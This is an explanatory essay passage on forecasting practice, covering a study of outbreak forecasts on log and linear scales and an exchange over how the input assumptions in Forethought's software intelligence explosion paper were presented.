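The log-scale forecasts tended to score better, especially two and three weeks ahead. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that the long tails improved the scores of forecasts that were otherwise too low, since most people underestimated the outbreak. They doubt that the forecasters intended such wide distributions, but could not check this with their data. The two scales also applied to different questions, so some of the difference in scores may come from the questions. The researchers recommend a randomised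 experiment that uses the same questions on both scales.

The combined forecasts also assigned probability to outcomes that had become nearly impossible. A week before the deadline for one question, Canada had already reported 260 cases, but the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of a final total below 38. On another question, a forecaster complained that about 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers. McAndrew and colleagues propose that platforms let people set the range of possible values before they draw a curve.

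### Guesses that look like evidence

A model with explicit priors can also give readers too much confidence in its inputs. A reader of Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion made this complaint about its estimate of the distance to the limits of software. For that estimate, the paper assumed a 3-fold to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. The reader asked why the gain could not be 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain it. They worried that people would take the paper's length, simulation and economic equations as evidence for its forecast.

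One of the paper's authors replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. Writing the guesses down as distributions let people see what they implied and substitute their own. The paper already contained prominent warnings, and reviewers had found the warnings in an earlier draft excessive. The author also argued that there was some evidence about the limits, because the efficiency gains needed for ten years of progress are large compared with past gains in machine learning.

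But the author accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that this input was especially poorly grounded and that the range for the limits should have been much wider. They removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast, and promised to state at the top that guesswork and subjective judgment had significantly influenced the results.

The case for an explicit model is convincing, since an informal forecast would rest on the same guesses and make them harder to find. The reader's concern is mainly about presentation, and a general warning only partly addresses it, because people would still not know how far the forecast could move. A sensitivity result would show them, for example, that raising the upper bound on the distance to the limit from 16 to 26 orders of magnitude raises the chance that software has room for ten years of progress from 60% to 80%.
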